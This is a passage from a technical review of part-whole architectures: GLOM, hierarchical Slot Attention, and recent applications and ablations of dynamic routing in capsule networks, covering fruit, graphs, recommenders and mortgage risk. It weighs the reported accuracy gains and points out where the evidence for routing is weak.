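GLOM places an identical column of neurons at every location in the image. Each column holds one vector per level, such as the part, the object and the scene at that location. All the locations on a face should end up with the same vector at the object level, and this island of identical vectors is the face's node in the parse tree. The locations on the nose form a smaller island one level down. No neurons are reserved for a particular node, so the network does not have to assign parts to capsules.

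The islands form over repeated updates. Each vector moves towards an average of its previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and the vectors at the same level in other columns. The last contribution is an attention-weighted average, in which location $y$ influences location $x$ with weight

$$w_{xy} = \frac{e^{\beta L_x\cdot L_y}}{\sum_z e^{\beta L_x\cdot L_z}}$$

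where $L_x$ is the vector at $x$ and $\beta$ controls how selective the attention is. Similar vectors pull each other closer, so GLOM keeps iteration and positive feedback from agreement. The agreement is now between locations at the same level, instead of between votes for a parent.

According to *Modern GLOM* (Modi and Rawat, 2026), GLOM had still not been successfully implemented five years after it was proposed. Modi and Rawat reject capsule routing because every layer has to solve an assignment problem between all its parts and all its wholes, and they argue that errors build up over several layers faster than dynamic routing can correct them. They also object to using a vector's length to represent whether a shape is present when the shape can be read in two ways at once, such as a diamond that is also a tilted square. Their alternative stores the relation between a part and its whole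 in the angle between two vectors. The paper presents no measurements, however, and they report that their own earlier GLOM-inspired network collapsed when they trained it to classify images.

*Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) measured part-whole structure in models that used Slot Attention instead of capsules. Slot Attention divides image features among a small set of vectors, called slots, over several passes. The slots compete for each feature through a softmax, as parent capsules compete for a child capsule, but a slot, unlike a capsule, has no fixed type. The researchers built one model that finds seven objects and then splits each into four parts, and another that finds 32 parts and groups them into seven objects. Both models took their features from a small pretrained vision network.

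On photographs with labeled parts, the two models located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the parts. The test was moderately strict and required the predicted and labeled regions to share at least half of their combined area. The models assigned parts to the correct parent 96% to 98% of the time, but the researchers could check this for less than 1% of the labeled parts.

The hierarchy only slightly improved accuracy on questions about images. The model that starts from objects reached 48.4%, compared with 47.5% for seven slots without a hierarchy and 48.1% for 35 such slots. The pretrained features with no grouping reached 49.3%. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that a hierarchical architecture is not sufficient, because reconstruction can succeed with many decompositions. A chair, for example, may be treated as one object, a seat with a back and legs, or a collection of surfaces. Mitterreiter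 and colleagues' capsule networks had the same ambiguity, since digit labels do not specify how to divide a digit into strokes.

### Dynamic routing in applications

Apart from the convergence proof by Ye and colleagues and new designs such as the cross-agreement routing of *MSPCaps* (2025), recent work still uses the 2017 procedure, often with little change. *Enhancing Antimicrobial Molecule Prediction via Dynamic Routing Capsule Networks* (2025) routes a molecule's features to two class capsules, one for antimicrobial and one for non-antimicrobial. *FastCaps* (2025) prunes CapsNet and simplifies its routing to run on reprogrammable chips. Mohr and Frochte (2026), in *One-Shot Identification with different neural network approaches*, use a pair of identical CapsNets to judge whether two pictures show the same object, and compare this pair with two convolutional designs.

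*Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues, 2026) applied dynamic routing to photographs of fruit on the branch, in bags or cut up on plates. The paper does not state the number of routing passes. Its network reached 98.28% accuracy on 19 kinds of fruit, compared with 95.61% for the best of ten pretrained convolutional networks.

Chattoraj and colleagues tested their additions one at a time. A standard CapsNet scored 96.72%, spacing out the pixels that each kernel covers raised this to 97.81%, and automated tuning added the rest of the gain. They credit routing for heatmaps that show the network responding to whole fruits instead of edges, but every version they tested used routing, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

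*PR-CapsNet* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the procedure to graphs, sets of points joined by links, such as papers that cite one another. It runs three passes but computes votes and agreement in a curved space, which suits graphs that contain both hierarchies and loops. On Citeseer, a dataset of 3,327 linked points in six classes, accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary routing, 69.8% with routing in a space of fixed curvature, and 75.5% when the network could combine several curvatures. The comparison did not include a version with equal couplings.

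In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the capsules entirely, which lowered accuracy on the citation dataset Cora from 83.8% to 80.1%. But the full model scores 87.6% on Cora in the paper's main results. Wang and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy, which is as large as the drop from removing the capsules.

### Two ablations of routing

*CapsID* uses routing to give each product in a shop a short code, so a recommender can predict the code of the next product a customer will want. At each position in the code, a set of capsules votes on how to describe the product, and the capsule with the largest coupling supplies the symbol. The system then subtracts the part of the description the capsules have explained and repeats the process for the next symbol.

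On a dataset of Amazon beauty products, the full system placed the right item among its top ten recommendations in 8.39% of cases, compared with 7.31% for a single routing pass. Accuracy stopped improving after three passes. The comparison is weaker evidence for routing than it appears, because the printed procedure doesn't match the experiment. In that procedure the logits start at zero, so after one pass all the couplings are equal and no capsule is favored. The one-pass version must have either broken the tie somehow or used the updated logits, and if it used the updated logits, it was not a control with equal couplings.

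A more basic difference from dynamic routing is that all the capsules at one position vote for the same output, and the softmax runs across their votes, as in a transformer, instead of across parents.

The clearest recent test of equal couplings comes from finance. *Capsule Network–Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (Tavakoli, Chandra and Bravo, 2025) uses financial news, the tone of that news, and elevation maps of the neighborhood to predict which of about 14,000 Dutch mortgages would run into trouble within three years. A separate network summarizes each input as a vector, from which the model computes several capsules. Three passes of dynamic routing then combine the capsules' votes. The logit update, as printed, uses the parent's total before squashing.

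The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method of combining the inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Capsules with dynamic routing | 0.692 |
| Capsules with votes averaged equally | 0.663 |
| Ordinary layer with as many weights | 0.648 |
| Joining the vectors end to end | 0.668 |

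Routing scores 0.029 higher than averaging the votes equally. The routed result, averaged over 30 runs, has a standard deviation of 0.021, but the paper gives no spread for the averaged votes or the ordinary layer, so it is hard to judge how reliable the gain is. Without routing, the capsules did slightly worse than joining the vectors.

Tavakoli and colleagues say that their capsules do not represent parts and wholes. For each input, the capsules and their votes are all linear functions of the same vector. Averaging the votes therefore reduces the two capsule layers to a single linear step, whereas routing makes the weights depend on the input. The gain might come from that flexibility rather than from agreement between votes. Computing the couplings directly from the vector, as self-routing does, would distinguish between the two explanations.
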